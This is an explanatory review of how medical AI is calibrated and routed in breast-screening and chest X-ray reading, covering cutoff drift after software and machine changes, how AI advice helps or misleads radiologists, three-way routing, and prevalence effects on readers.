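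Kheiron then set a separate cutoff for each software version. The researchers tested these cutoffs on 45,444 examinations that were not used in the calibration.

| | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset cutoff | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, recalibrated cutoffs | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First radiologist | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% |

Recalibration avoided about 16,000 recalls but caused Mia to miss 21 more of the 303 screen-detected cancers, or one for every 760 recalls avoided. Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the first radiologist, so de Vries and colleagues recommend using it with human readers.

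The cutoff for the upgraded software is based on little evidence. So few women with cancer had been screened after the upgrade that the researchers had to send Kheiron 35 more examinations from such women. The first radiologist's record covers only 66 screen-detected cancers from that period. Even if all 66 had been above the new cutoff, the unit could have concluded with 95% confidence only that fewer than 4.4% of cancers fall below it.

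The Scottish upgrade raised scores, which is easier to notice than a drop because, in a triage programme, the queue for second readings would have tripled within days. An upgrade that lowered scores would shorten the queue, which staff might welcome, but more cancers would be read by only one reader.

### Scores from different machines

In the Swiss programme, AI risk scores differed by machine manufacturer. Screening sites used machines from Siemens, GE and Philips, and a commercial AI called ProFound scored every examination from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens images, 8 on GE images and 3 on Philips images. Among women with screen-detected cancer, the medians were 75, 74 and 28, respectively. The AI was licensed for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference.

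Blum and colleagues compared a single cutoff of 23 with a separate cutoff for each machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged at 23 | 67 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 23 of 35 |
| Machine's own cutoff | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Examinations flagged at own cutoff | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers flagged at own cutoff | 65 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 27 of 35 |
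| Cancers found by double reading | 62 of 74 | 20 of 21 | 33 of 35 |

With separate cutoffs, the AI flagged a third fewer examinations overall but flagged two more cancers. The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same examinations they used for the comparison.

On Philips images, the AI still missed eight of the 35 cancers at its own cutoff, while double reading missed two. Moving a cutoff changes how many examinations score above it but not their order, so it cannot help when the AI ranks cancers below healthy breasts. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI's training included too few Philips images, and conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines.

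Each combination of AI and machine needs its own test, because Philips machines are a problem for only some AI systems. Schurz and colleagues found that all three of their AI systems did better on Philips images than on GE images. In the Norwegian evaluation, which used a different product, the area under the curve was 0.927 on Siemens machines, 0.921 on Hologic, 0.900 on Philips and 0.895 on GE.

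Separate cutoffs also complicate the radiologists' work. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Swiss programme's Philips machines but falls below the cutoff on its Siemens machines. A radiologist who reads images from both and sees the scores could dismiss a real finding because 28 looks low. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes could avoid this by using the same machines at all sites.

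### Who is in the calibration sample

Schurz and colleagues tested how much damage it does to set cutoffs on the wrong sample. For each of three AI systems, they chose cutoffs that would make the AI match the detection rate of double reading in the wrong sample, then applied those cutoffs to the women they were meant for.

| Mistake in the calibration sample | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
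|---|---|---|
| Philips images, for use on GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images, for use on Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Cancers from women up to 55, healthy women over 55 | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
| Cancers from recent years, healthy women from earlier years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| No women with the densest breasts | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

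Cutoffs did the most harm when they had been calibrated on a different manufacturer's machines. If a hospital calibrated its cutoff on Philips images and then bought GE machines, the AI could miss up to a third of the cancers it would otherwise detect.

The AI systems were less accurate for younger women, presumably because their breasts tend to be denser. If most of the cancers in a sample come from younger women, a cutoff set low enough to catch them will flag far too many healthy women in the whole population. A hospital could easily make a similar mistake by borrowing data from a country that screens different ages. For example, Sweden screens women from 40 to 74, and Britain from 50 to 70.

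The mistake with years arises when a hospital collects its cancer cases from one period and its examinations of healthy people from another. The researchers attribute most of the effect to changes in the machines and their software between the two periods. Such changes were also the cause in Scotland.

Matching a detection rate also has a weakness, because the rate depends on how common cancer is in the sample. To find 4 cancers per 1,000 women, an AI needs a sensitivity of 53% if 7.5 per 1,000 have cancer, and 57% if 7 do. Differences in how common cancer is may explain some of the smaller effects in the table. Only about 3% of the women had the densest breasts, which seems too few to raise false positives by a third.

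The same study also showed that calibration can use far fewer examinations. The researchers took all 867 examinations with cancer from 2017 but only 4,334 of the 40,022 healthy ones, then gave the healthy ones more weight to restore the true proportions. The accuracy estimates were nearly the same as with the full set. A hospital can therefore store and process about an eighth of its examinations for calibration, as long as it keeps all those with cancer and samples the healthy ones at random.

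### New versions of the AI

An update to the AI can change which women score above a cutoff, even if the number above it barely changes. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian examinations. MASAI used version 1.7, and version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that scored 10 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
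| Screen-detected cancers that scored 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Screen-detected cancers that scored 1–7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Radiologists' false positives that scored 10 | 774 of 3,071 | 963 of 3,071 |

The new version is clearly better at ranking screen-detected cancers. A programme that left examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have missed 10 of these cancers with the new version, compared with 32 with the old one, while clearing almost the same number of examinations.

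But some women would have been worse off under MASAI's rule, because each examination that the update moved down from a score of 10 would have lost its second reader. The update moved 58 screen-detected cancers up to a score of 10 and 11 down from it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had given the breast a score of 3 or more, so the signs were fairly clear. Among the interval cancers, 23 moved up and 24 moved down, so the total hardly changed.

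More of the radiologists' false positives also scored 10 with the new version. Those radiologists had worked without AI, and seeing a score of 10 might have made them even more inclined to recall these healthy women. The update could therefore raise the recall rate in a programme that shows readers the scores.

Nobody can run a trial of MASAI's size for every update to the AI. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This would show which cancers a new version scores differently, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

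### A procedure for setting and resetting cutoffs

These studies suggest the following procedure, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. The unit runs the AI silently on all new examinations for several weeks. For each examination, the unit records the score, the AI version, the X-ray machine and its software version, and the woman's age.
2. Staff compare the scores from different machines and set a cutoff by one of the four methods. If a machine's scores clearly differ from the rest, it gets its own cutoff.
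3. The unit runs the AI on stored examinations of women with known cancers, including interval cancers, from the same machines and software. Someone independent of the manufacturer counts the cancers below the cutoff. In Scotland, Kheiron calculated the cutoffs but could not see the outcomes of the examinations used to test them.
4. Once the AI is in use, staff plot the share of examinations above each cutoff every month, separately for each machine. If a machine takes 1,000 examinations a month and the expected share is 10%, chance will rarely push the share below 7.2% or above 12.8%.
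5. The unit repeats the first three steps before any planned change to the AI, the machines, their software or the groups of women it invites. It also does so if the share leaves its normal range and a check of the records finds no innocent explanation. Until it has a new cutoff, it returns to ordinary double reading.

A jump as large as the one in Scotland would stand out after a few days' examinations. A smaller change, such as a fall from MASAI's intended share of 10% to its actual 7.2%, would be at the edge of the normal range after a month on one machine, but clear after 4,000 examinations.

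De Vries and colleagues doubt that many hospitals could do all this themselves, because they lack the data or the technical skill. They propose a national system with representative sets of examinations that could help set cutoffs for all hospitals. It could also supply the cancer cases that a single hospital lacks, provided it covered the machines and software versions in use. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* cautions that cutoffs from one population may not suit programmes with a different setting or workflow, so each hospital would still have to check its own scores.

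### Failures that the scores do not reveal

Cancers are too rare to affect the distribution of scores much. In MASAI's safety analysis, 208 of the 2,875 examinations that scored 10 contained a detected cancer. If the AI had missed these cancers and given all 208 examinations low scores, the share of examinations scoring 10 would have fallen only from 7.2% to 6.7%. Monthly variation on a single machine could easily hide a fall that small.

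The update from version 1.7 to 2.1 would be just as hard to spot on a chart of scores, because it raised the share of scores at 10 by about half a percentage point while 35 cancers no longer scored 10. The chart also would not reveal confident errors on unfamiliar images if their scores looked ordinary, or a cutoff that suits most women but fails one group of patients.

A better warning sign is the share of detected cancers that score above the cutoff. In MASAI's safety analysis, it was 85%. If it fell to 75%, a unit would probably notice after about 100 cancers, which would take roughly 16,000 examinations at the AI group's detection rate. MASAI's investigators also watched the overall recall rate during the trial, because a drop below the 2.1% recorded in the six months before the trial could have meant that readers were finding fewer cancers.

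Both checks depend on cancers that someone has found. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* points out that women whom the AI flagged but the radiologists did not recall had no further tests, so some apparent false alarms may have been cancers. If nobody reads the low-scoring examinations, the cancers in them are also missing from the count, and the share of counted cancers above the cutoff stays at 100% however many the AI misses.

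## Does routing keep AI advice away from the cases it harms?

A cutoff determines who reads an examination, but a clinician who reads it may still see the AI's answer, which can make her less accurate than she would be alone. To prevent this, a routing rule would have to identify such cases in advance and withhold the AI's answer.

### What advice did to 227 radiologists

The most detailed evidence on when AI advice helps and hurts comes from an experiment on chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. The advice came from CheXpert, an academic AI from 2019 that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each of 14 findings. Radiologists read each X-ray on its own, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's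 clinical history, or with both. They gave a probability for each finding and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in every condition, at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients without advice and then again with it. The last two designs show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

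Most of these findings have no definitive test, so an answer counts as correct here if it agrees with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI agreed with the experts more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, yet showing radiologists its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. They did take the AI into account, as the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought radiologists 4% closer to the experts' verdict.

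AI advice had little effect on average because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It helped when the AI gave a finding a probability below 0.2, and hurt when the AI was unsure, roughly between 0.2 and 0.6. It also appeared to help radiologists who had been unsure on their own and to hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker because the same unaided answers were used to group the radiologists and to measure the effect of advice. A radiologist who by chance gives an unusually good answer the first time will tend to do worse the second time, with or without advice. Grouping cases by the AI's score avoids this problem, and a router has access to that score.

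### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds with advice) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(odds alone).

*L* measures how strongly the AI's score points to the finding, *b* is the weight the radiologist gives that evidence, and *d* is the weight she gives her own view. An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and include in *L* only the evidence the AI adds to what she already knows. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' behavior, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the radiologist treated the AI's score as independent of her own view.

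The low value of *b* means that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. Underweighting alone cannot make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm occurs because radiologists treat the prediction as independent of their own judgment, even though both are based on the same image.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the probability at 30%. The AI detects the same patch and gives 40%. If the AI's score is based entirely on that patch, it adds no new evidence and she should stay at 30%. But 40% is twice the usual rate, so the score looks like further evidence, and with the estimated weights she would move to 38%.

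The researchers used the model to sort readings by whether AI advice should help or hurt, then compared the predictions with what happened. They measured error as the gap, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict.

| Predicted effect of advice | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Could go either way | 52.4% | +3.2 |
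| Hurts | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by each group's share of the readings, these effects add up to only 0.2 points of extra error, because a large gain on a quarter of the readings nearly offset smaller losses on the rest. The contrast between the groups is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the sorting also used the unaided answers. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not the model.

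### Several papers on one experiment

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues report that inaccurate AI predictions made 140 radiologists perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues call this study a secondary analysis of their data. It uses the same 324 patients and radiologists from two of their three designs, so it does not independently confirm their result.

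The data are public as Collab-CXR. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe the collection in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* and trace it to the same experiment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the data and also finds that radiologists underweight the AI. These papers do not confirm one another independently, because an unusual sample of 324 patients or unusually confusing advice from CheXpert would affect them all.

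Yu and colleagues add a breakdown by how wrong the AI was, across 15 findings. They measure the AI's error as the distance between its probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| AI's error | Radiologists' average improvement with advice |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | +0.7 |
| 20–40 | −1.5 |
| 40–60 | −3.6 |
| 60–80 | −6.6 |
| 80–100 | −16.8 |

About four-fifths of the readings are in the first row, and only 371 are in the last. Advice therefore helped slightly on most readings and did serious harm on a few.

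The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists got worse when its probability was at least 20 points too high, but improved on average when it was up to 60 points too low. Perhaps they tended to overestimate the probability of these findings themselves, so a low score moved their estimates closer to the experts'. Yu and colleagues warn against reading such patterns as cause and effect, because the cases the AI gets wrong differ from the others in many ways.

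In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an independent study of 69 physicians, participants were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI answer, presumably because those cases were hard for everyone. A study that only compares accuracy after right and wrong advice will therefore exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. To measure that harm, a study has to compare the same kind of case with and without advice, as the Collab-CXR experiment did.

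Since a router cannot know the AI's error in advance, it needs a substitute such as the AI's score.

#### Choosing by reader instead of by case

On the two broad findings, 48% of radiologists improved on average with AI advice, but a hospital would find it hard to give advice only to them. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, familiarity with AI and unaided accuracy did not predict who would benefit.

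Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that the average accuracy of all 227 radiologists across 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI advice. Radiologists tended to gain more if they were less accurate or had more realistic confidence in their own answers, with the other trait held equal. A typical difference in either trait was associated with a difference in gain of only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, and neither association was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists. This evidence is too weak to justify deciding which radiologists may see the AI's advice.

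### The case for keeping human and AI decisions apart

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer.

When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its advice makes radiologists better, but they still do worse than the AI alone. Reading with advice also took about 4% longer, so the AI might as well decide these cases by itself. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, but advice makes them worse, so they should read without it. This leaves few cases where having radiologists read with AI advice is the best choice.

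The researchers then calculated the best policy for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. As that cost rises, the share of cases that go to a human grows and then levels off at 51%. Most of these go to a radiologist who gets no AI advice.

The argument depends on radiologists continuing to misuse the advice. For an ideal reasoner, "clinician alone" would never be better than "clinician with advice", because she could give the AI's score the weight it deserves, including none. In the same calculation with ideal reasoners, the AI alone decides 21% of cases even when a missed finding costs $10,000, and the human share rises because radiologists now work with the AI.

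It is uncertain whether the premise holds outside the experiment. The radiologists had seen 50 sample X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they began, so a short introduction evidently does not fix the problem. Longer practice might, but Yu and colleagues could not test whether radiologists improved as they read more cases. The form of the advice may matter too. CheXpert gave a list of probabilities with no marks on the image, so a radiologist could not tell whether the AI had reacted to the patch she had already considered.

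The calculation also treats one finding at a time, but radiologists check a real chest X-ray for many. If five findings each needed a human on half of all X-rays, independently of one another, a radiologist would still have to open 97% of the images, and much of the saving would disappear.

### Three choices instead of two

In ordinary deferral, the router compares the AI's probability of being right, *a*, with *h* − *c*, where *h* is the clinician's probability of being right without the AI's advice and *c* is the penalty for asking her. A third option is to ask her and show her the advice, which gives her a probability *g* of being right. The router then picks the largest of *a*, *h* − *c* and *g* − *c*. If the advice does not change how long she takes, the choice between showing and hiding it depends only on whether *g* is larger than *h*.

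In the following invented cases, asking the clinician is free.

| Case | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with advice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, AI nearly certain | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | AI alone |
| Faint patch, AI unsure | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Clinician alone |
| Patch that the patient's history helps to explain | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Clinician with advice |
| Slightly enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | AI alone |

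With 100 cases of each kind, the AI alone would make 72 errors, clinicians alone 65, and clinicians who always see the advice 59. A router that chooses between the AI and an unaided clinician would make 50, and one that chooses between the AI and an advised clinician would make 52. A router that chooses among all three would make 42.

*g* is hard to estimate because a programme can learn it only by showing its radiologists the AI's advice and recording what they do. A new version of the AI, or a new way of displaying its output, may change *g*.

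A routing rule can do more than show or hide the AI's advice. Gao and colleagues treat the way advice is displayed as part of the rule, which might add a warning or present the AI's confidence differently from case to case. Their framework also allows a formula to combine the AI's answer with the human's after both are given.

A statistical formula that combines the radiologists' unaided answers with the AI's scores could avoid the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this combination would have an area under the curve of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologist would never see the AI's advice, so it could not mislead her. But she might change her answers if she knew that a formula would adjust them, and the experiment did not test that.

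### A router trained on the experiment

Sun and colleagues, whose two-way router did no better than the AI alone, also trained three-way routers on Collab-CXR. The best one sent 38% of labels to a human and was right on 97.5% of all labels. Radiologists who always saw the AI's advice were right on 92.3%, barely better than the AI or the radiologists alone. If the result is sound, showing advice selectively removes about two-thirds of the errors made when radiologists always see it.

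There are good reasons to doubt that routing keeps AI advice away from the cases it harms. The router reached 97.5% accuracy when its only input was the name of the finding. Adding the AI's output did not improve on this, and adding general image features made it worse. A router given only the name must send all questions about the same finding to the same option. For example, it might send every question about an enlarged heart to the AI and every question about pneumonia to a radiologist with AI advice. Apart from chance variation in the test images, its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the average, across the 14 findings, of the accuracy of the best of the three options for each finding.

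For the ceiling to reach 97.5%, the error rate of the best option for each finding would have to average 2.5%, although each option averages about 8%. On a typical finding, the other two options would therefore need error rates about eight percentage points higher than the best one's.

The ordinary router's failure makes this hard to believe. It was also given the finding's name, and it could choose between the AI and the unaided radiologists. If those two had differed greatly on individual findings, it should have gained a lot. Sun and colleagues suspect that it learned accidental patterns, but a choice between two options for each of 14 findings is too simple to pick up many of them.

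Suppose instead that the AI and the unaided radiologists were about equally accurate on every finding. The whole gain would then have to come from the advised radiologists, who would have to beat the AI by a wide margin on some findings and trail it by nearly as much on others, with an average gap of almost 11 points. A radiologist who combines her own judgment with the AI's would not normally end up so much more or less accurate than either alone.

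Sun and colleagues plot the accuracy of all three options for each finding, and the dataset is public, so other researchers can calculate the ceiling directly. If the ceiling is below 97.5% by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the evaluation.

Another doubt is that the router learned about an average of several radiologists, which tends to be more accurate than a single radiologist. It is also unclear which readings went into that average, because two papers describe the data differently. Sun and colleagues describe readings by up to 10 radiologists of 106 findings, with advice from CheXbert, a program that labels written reports. Moehring and colleagues describe 227 radiologists, 104 findings and advice from CheXpert.

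A sample of 324 images is small for judging rare findings. A finding present in 3% of patients would appear in about ten images, and only some of those would be in the test set.

#### Simulated advice

Sun and colleagues report similar gains on two larger collections of chest X-rays, with accuracies of 98.8% and 96.9%. Those collections contain no readings with AI advice, so the researchers simulated both the AI and the advised radiologist by randomly flipping some of the correct answers, at a rate that depended on the finding.

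Simulating errors at random makes routing look easy. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images show a finding, the simulated AI is wrong on 9% of images, and the simulated advised radiologist is wrong on 10%, close to the error rates in the first collection. The AI reports the finding on 1,310 images, of which 855 are false alarms, and misses it on 45. A router that passes every positive answer to the advised radiologist leaves 131 errors on those images plus the 45 misses, for an accuracy of 98.2%. The rule uses only the AI's answer, and it works because the simulated radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's. In the real experiment, however, the AI and the radiologists tended to rate the same images as suspicious.

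Even if the 97.5% were correct, it would not show that a router can protect patients from harmful advice case by case. A rule based on the finding's name treats all patients with suspected pneumonia alike, including those about whom the advice will mislead the radiologist. The rule would also save little labour, because a radiologist would still have to check every X-ray for some findings.

### Advice in breast screening

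Screening trials have mostly chosen how many people read an examination, and some have also varied what the readers see.

| Rule | Low scores | Scores in between | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, who sees the score | One radiologist, who sees the score, with marks at 8 and 9 | Two radiologists, who see the score and marks |
| Decision referral (PRAIM) | Radiologists see a "normal" label | No advice | A warning, only after a radiologist has passed the images as normal |
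| AITIC | AI alone | Two radiologists with AI support | Two radiologists with AI support |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Radiologists read without advice | Radiologists read without advice | Radiologists read without advice, then a consensus discussion considers the AI's flag |

MASAI's rule did not keep AI advice away from the cases where it might mislead. The score determined how many clinicians read each case, but all of them had the AI's advice. Decision referral comes closest to what the chest X-ray results support, because it withholds the AI's opinion when the AI's confidence is low. AITIC's AI strategy left cases at one end of the scale to the AI alone, but never left a case to a clinician without AI.

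The chest X-ray pattern may not carry over to mammography. In MASAI's safety analysis, 28% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag had a detected cancer, compared with 3% of the other women with a score of 10. Even the extra-high-risk flag thus corresponded to a probability of disease in the range where CheXpert's advice did harm. Yet MASAI's AI group had 29% more detected cancers with hardly any more false positives, and most of the cancers detected in that group had a score of 10. Breast radiologists may use a mark on a suspicious spot better than chest radiologists use a bare probability.

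Low scores are more worrying, because they can reassure a radiologist when the AI has missed a cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists found fewer cancers among examinations marked normal when at least one reader could see the mark, which is weak evidence of this effect.

Few cancers are at stake. In MASAI's safety analysis, only six of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7. If the low scores had made radiologists miss another six, a programme could reasonably accept that in exchange for the gains elsewhere, but the harm would fall on different women from those who benefit.

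### What an average can hide

In the invented table of chest X-rays, showing AI advice to every clinician cuts total errors from 65 to 59 but raises errors from 20 to 30 on faint patches. A trial that reported only total errors would favour showing advice to everyone.

MASAI's results could hide a similar loss. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in its AI group, either at screening or afterwards. Suppose 21 of these were of a kind the AI scores low, and radiologists found seven of them with the AI's advice but would have found 14 without it. The advice would have halved detection of these cancers, yet screening would still have found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. The noninferiority result for interval cancers does not rule out such a loss, because its 20% margin applies to all women together.

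To detect such harm, researchers would have to define the groups before seeing the results, using only information available to the router, such as the AI's score, breast density or the type of lesion marked. Within each group, they would randomly show or hide the advice, then count the cancers found and the interval cancers. They would need to keep the number of groups small. If advice harmed nobody and they tested 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a significant difference. A non-significant result in a small group would not prove safety, so each group would need its own margin for acceptable harm.

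For low scores, such a trial would have to be very large. If seeing the "normal" mark lowers detection from 2.3 to 1.3 per 10,000, as PRAIM's figures suggest, the trial would need about 280,000 examinations marked normal in each group for an 80% chance of showing the effect. The two groups together would need more than twice as many of these examinations as PRAIM had in total.

A cheaper option is a reading experiment, in which the same radiologists read a mix of low-scoring cancers and healthy examinations with and without the AI score, several weeks apart. The Norwegian evaluation of a million examinations could supply 107 cancers that screening found even though the AI ranked them in the lowest 70%. Radiologists may behave differently in an experiment, where cancer is common and no patient is waiting. But the experiment would help estimate how many of these cancers radiologists would miss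 because of a low score, and the screening data show how often such cancers occur. If low scores made radiologists miss a fifth of them, a programme like Norway's would lose 21 of its 5,977 screen-detected cancers, or 0.4%.

To avoid even this loss, a programme would have to hide every score until the radiologist had recorded a first verdict, much as MASAI did with its marks. If it hid only the low scores, she could infer that a missing score was low.

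## How do clinicians change once cases are routed to them?

A radiologist learns something about a case from how it was routed, even if she never sees a score. MASAI kept separate worklists for single and double reading, so anyone who opened an examination on the double-reading list knew that the AI had scored it 10. In the safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, screening found about 1 cancer per 1,000 examinations on the single-reading list and 72 per 1,000 on the double-reading list. The odds of a detected cancer (women with one divided by women without) were about 80 times as high on the double-reading list. Counting interval cancers would lower that ratio to perhaps 45, since the AI probably scored more than half of them below 10.

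The basic deferral rule ignores this, because it assumes that a clinician is equally accurate on a case however it reaches her. But a sensible radiologist would take the list into account. Suppose a faint patch is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without. On an unsorted list with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with such a patch has a 4.8% chance of cancer. A woman with the same patch has a 1% chance on the single-reading list and a 44% chance on the double-reading list. A radiologist could reasonably clear the woman on the single-reading list and recall the other two.

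The calculation treats the patch as new evidence, although the AI has analysed the same image. If the score already reflects the patch, the true chances are closer to the averages for the two lists, 0.1% and 7%. The adjustment is safest for evidence the AI didn't have, such as a change since the last mammogram.

### When cancers are rare

People who search images for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In laboratory experiments, observers become less willing to call an ambiguous object a target when targets are rare, stop looking sooner, and raise fewer false alarms.

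Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on mammograms. Over nine months they slipped 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Each examination went to one radiologist, and cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the cases they read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 examinations, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

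The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Their false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six, so the signs were visible.

Besides the difference in prevalence, laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should, if anything, have made them less careful, but clinical work also brings interruptions and time pressure. The 30% is also imprecise because it comes from one reading of each of 50 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%.

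Besides demanding more evidence when cancer was rare, the radiologists may have been somewhat worse in the clinic at telling it from healthy tissue. If they had only demanded more evidence, the standard bell-curve model of detection predicts that false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. False alarms fell only to 20%, but that is five more than predicted among 50 healthy examinations, so chance could explain the gap. A stricter standard spares some healthy women a recall in exchange for the missed cancers, whereas poorer discrimination has no such benefit. Evans and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which prevalence did not change how well readers could tell cancer from healthy tissue.

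Raising the prevalence of cancer from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 100, which is similar to the gap between MASAI's two lists. But the rates on those lists are much lower, at 0.1% and 7%, and the experiment did not measure how many more cancers radiologists miss at the lower rate than at the higher one.

### MASAI's deliberate bias

MASAI's investigators wanted the scores to influence their radiologists. Lång and colleagues hypothesised that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women from the list where they knew cancer was rare, and miss fewer cancers on the list where they knew it was common. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

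Sorting can reduce the total number of missed cancers, even if radiologists miss more on the low-risk list, provided the improvement on the high-risk list is large enough. Suppose there are 240 visible cancers on the high-risk list and 40 on the low-risk list, and that radiologists reading an unsorted list would miss a quarter of each, or 70 in all. If sorting lowers the miss rate to 20% on the high-risk list and raises it to 30% on the low-risk list, they miss 12 fewer cancers on the first and two more on the second, for a total of 60.

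MASAI's safety analysis gives some indirect evidence that the scores biased radiologists as intended. Radiologists recalled 1.1% of the women on the single-reading list for what turned out not to be cancer, compared with 7.2% of those with a score of 10, between six and seven times the rate. In the Norwegian study of two Transpara versions, radiologists who never saw the scores also recalled healthy women with high scores more often, but only at about three times the rate (6.5% against 2.2%). The intended bias would produce a larger ratio in MASAI, but so would having two radiologists read the high-scoring examinations and only one read the rest, as the trial did. The trial's planned analysis of scores in its control group should give a better comparison.

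Lång and colleagues conclude that access to the AI's output did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the overall false-positive rate was unchanged. But that rate doesn't measure missed cancers. If low scores made radiologists careless, they would miss more cancers and recall fewer healthy women, which would not raise the false-positive rate.

Despite the instruction to recall women with an extra-high-risk flag, radiologists in the full trial recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged. They clearly did not follow the flag automatically, and Hernström and colleagues take this to show how much a low false-positive rate depends on radiologists having the final say. But the figure does not show that the 400 or so dismissals were right, as some of those women may have had a cancer that surfaced later. It also does not show whether radiologists are too easily reassured by low scores,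 because all of these women scored in about the top 1%.

If the AI gives a cancer a score of 1 to 7, only one radiologist has a chance to catch it, and experience could make that radiologist trust the AI more. In the safety analysis, 72% of the women recalled with an extra-high-risk flag had cancer, so radiologists often saw the AI proved right. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, they found one cancer per 5,000, which is roughly the number many of them read in a year, so they would seldom have seen the AI proved wrong. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead to over-reliance over time. This is conjecture so far, and the trial's rising detection rate could equally mean that the radiologists were learning to use the AI well.

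A programme could check this using a method that Evans and colleagues suggest as a routine audit. The programme would take old examinations with cancer that the AI had scored low, add them to the single-reading list, and count how many the readers missed. None of the radiologists in the original experiment reported noticing the inserted cases. Adding 50 to the 37,000 examinations on MASAI's list would raise its cancer rate only from about 1 to 2 per 1,000.

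### Telling people that the AI deferred

People can also infer something about a case from being told that the AI deferred it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of deferral messages on 198 people recruited online, who judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The task was not medical and the participants were not experts.

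Each participant judged 80 photographs, all of which the AI had deferred. The screen showed each photograph with the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred, both, or neither. The table gives the share of correct answers. The two figures for the conditions that included the prediction are derived from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
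|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

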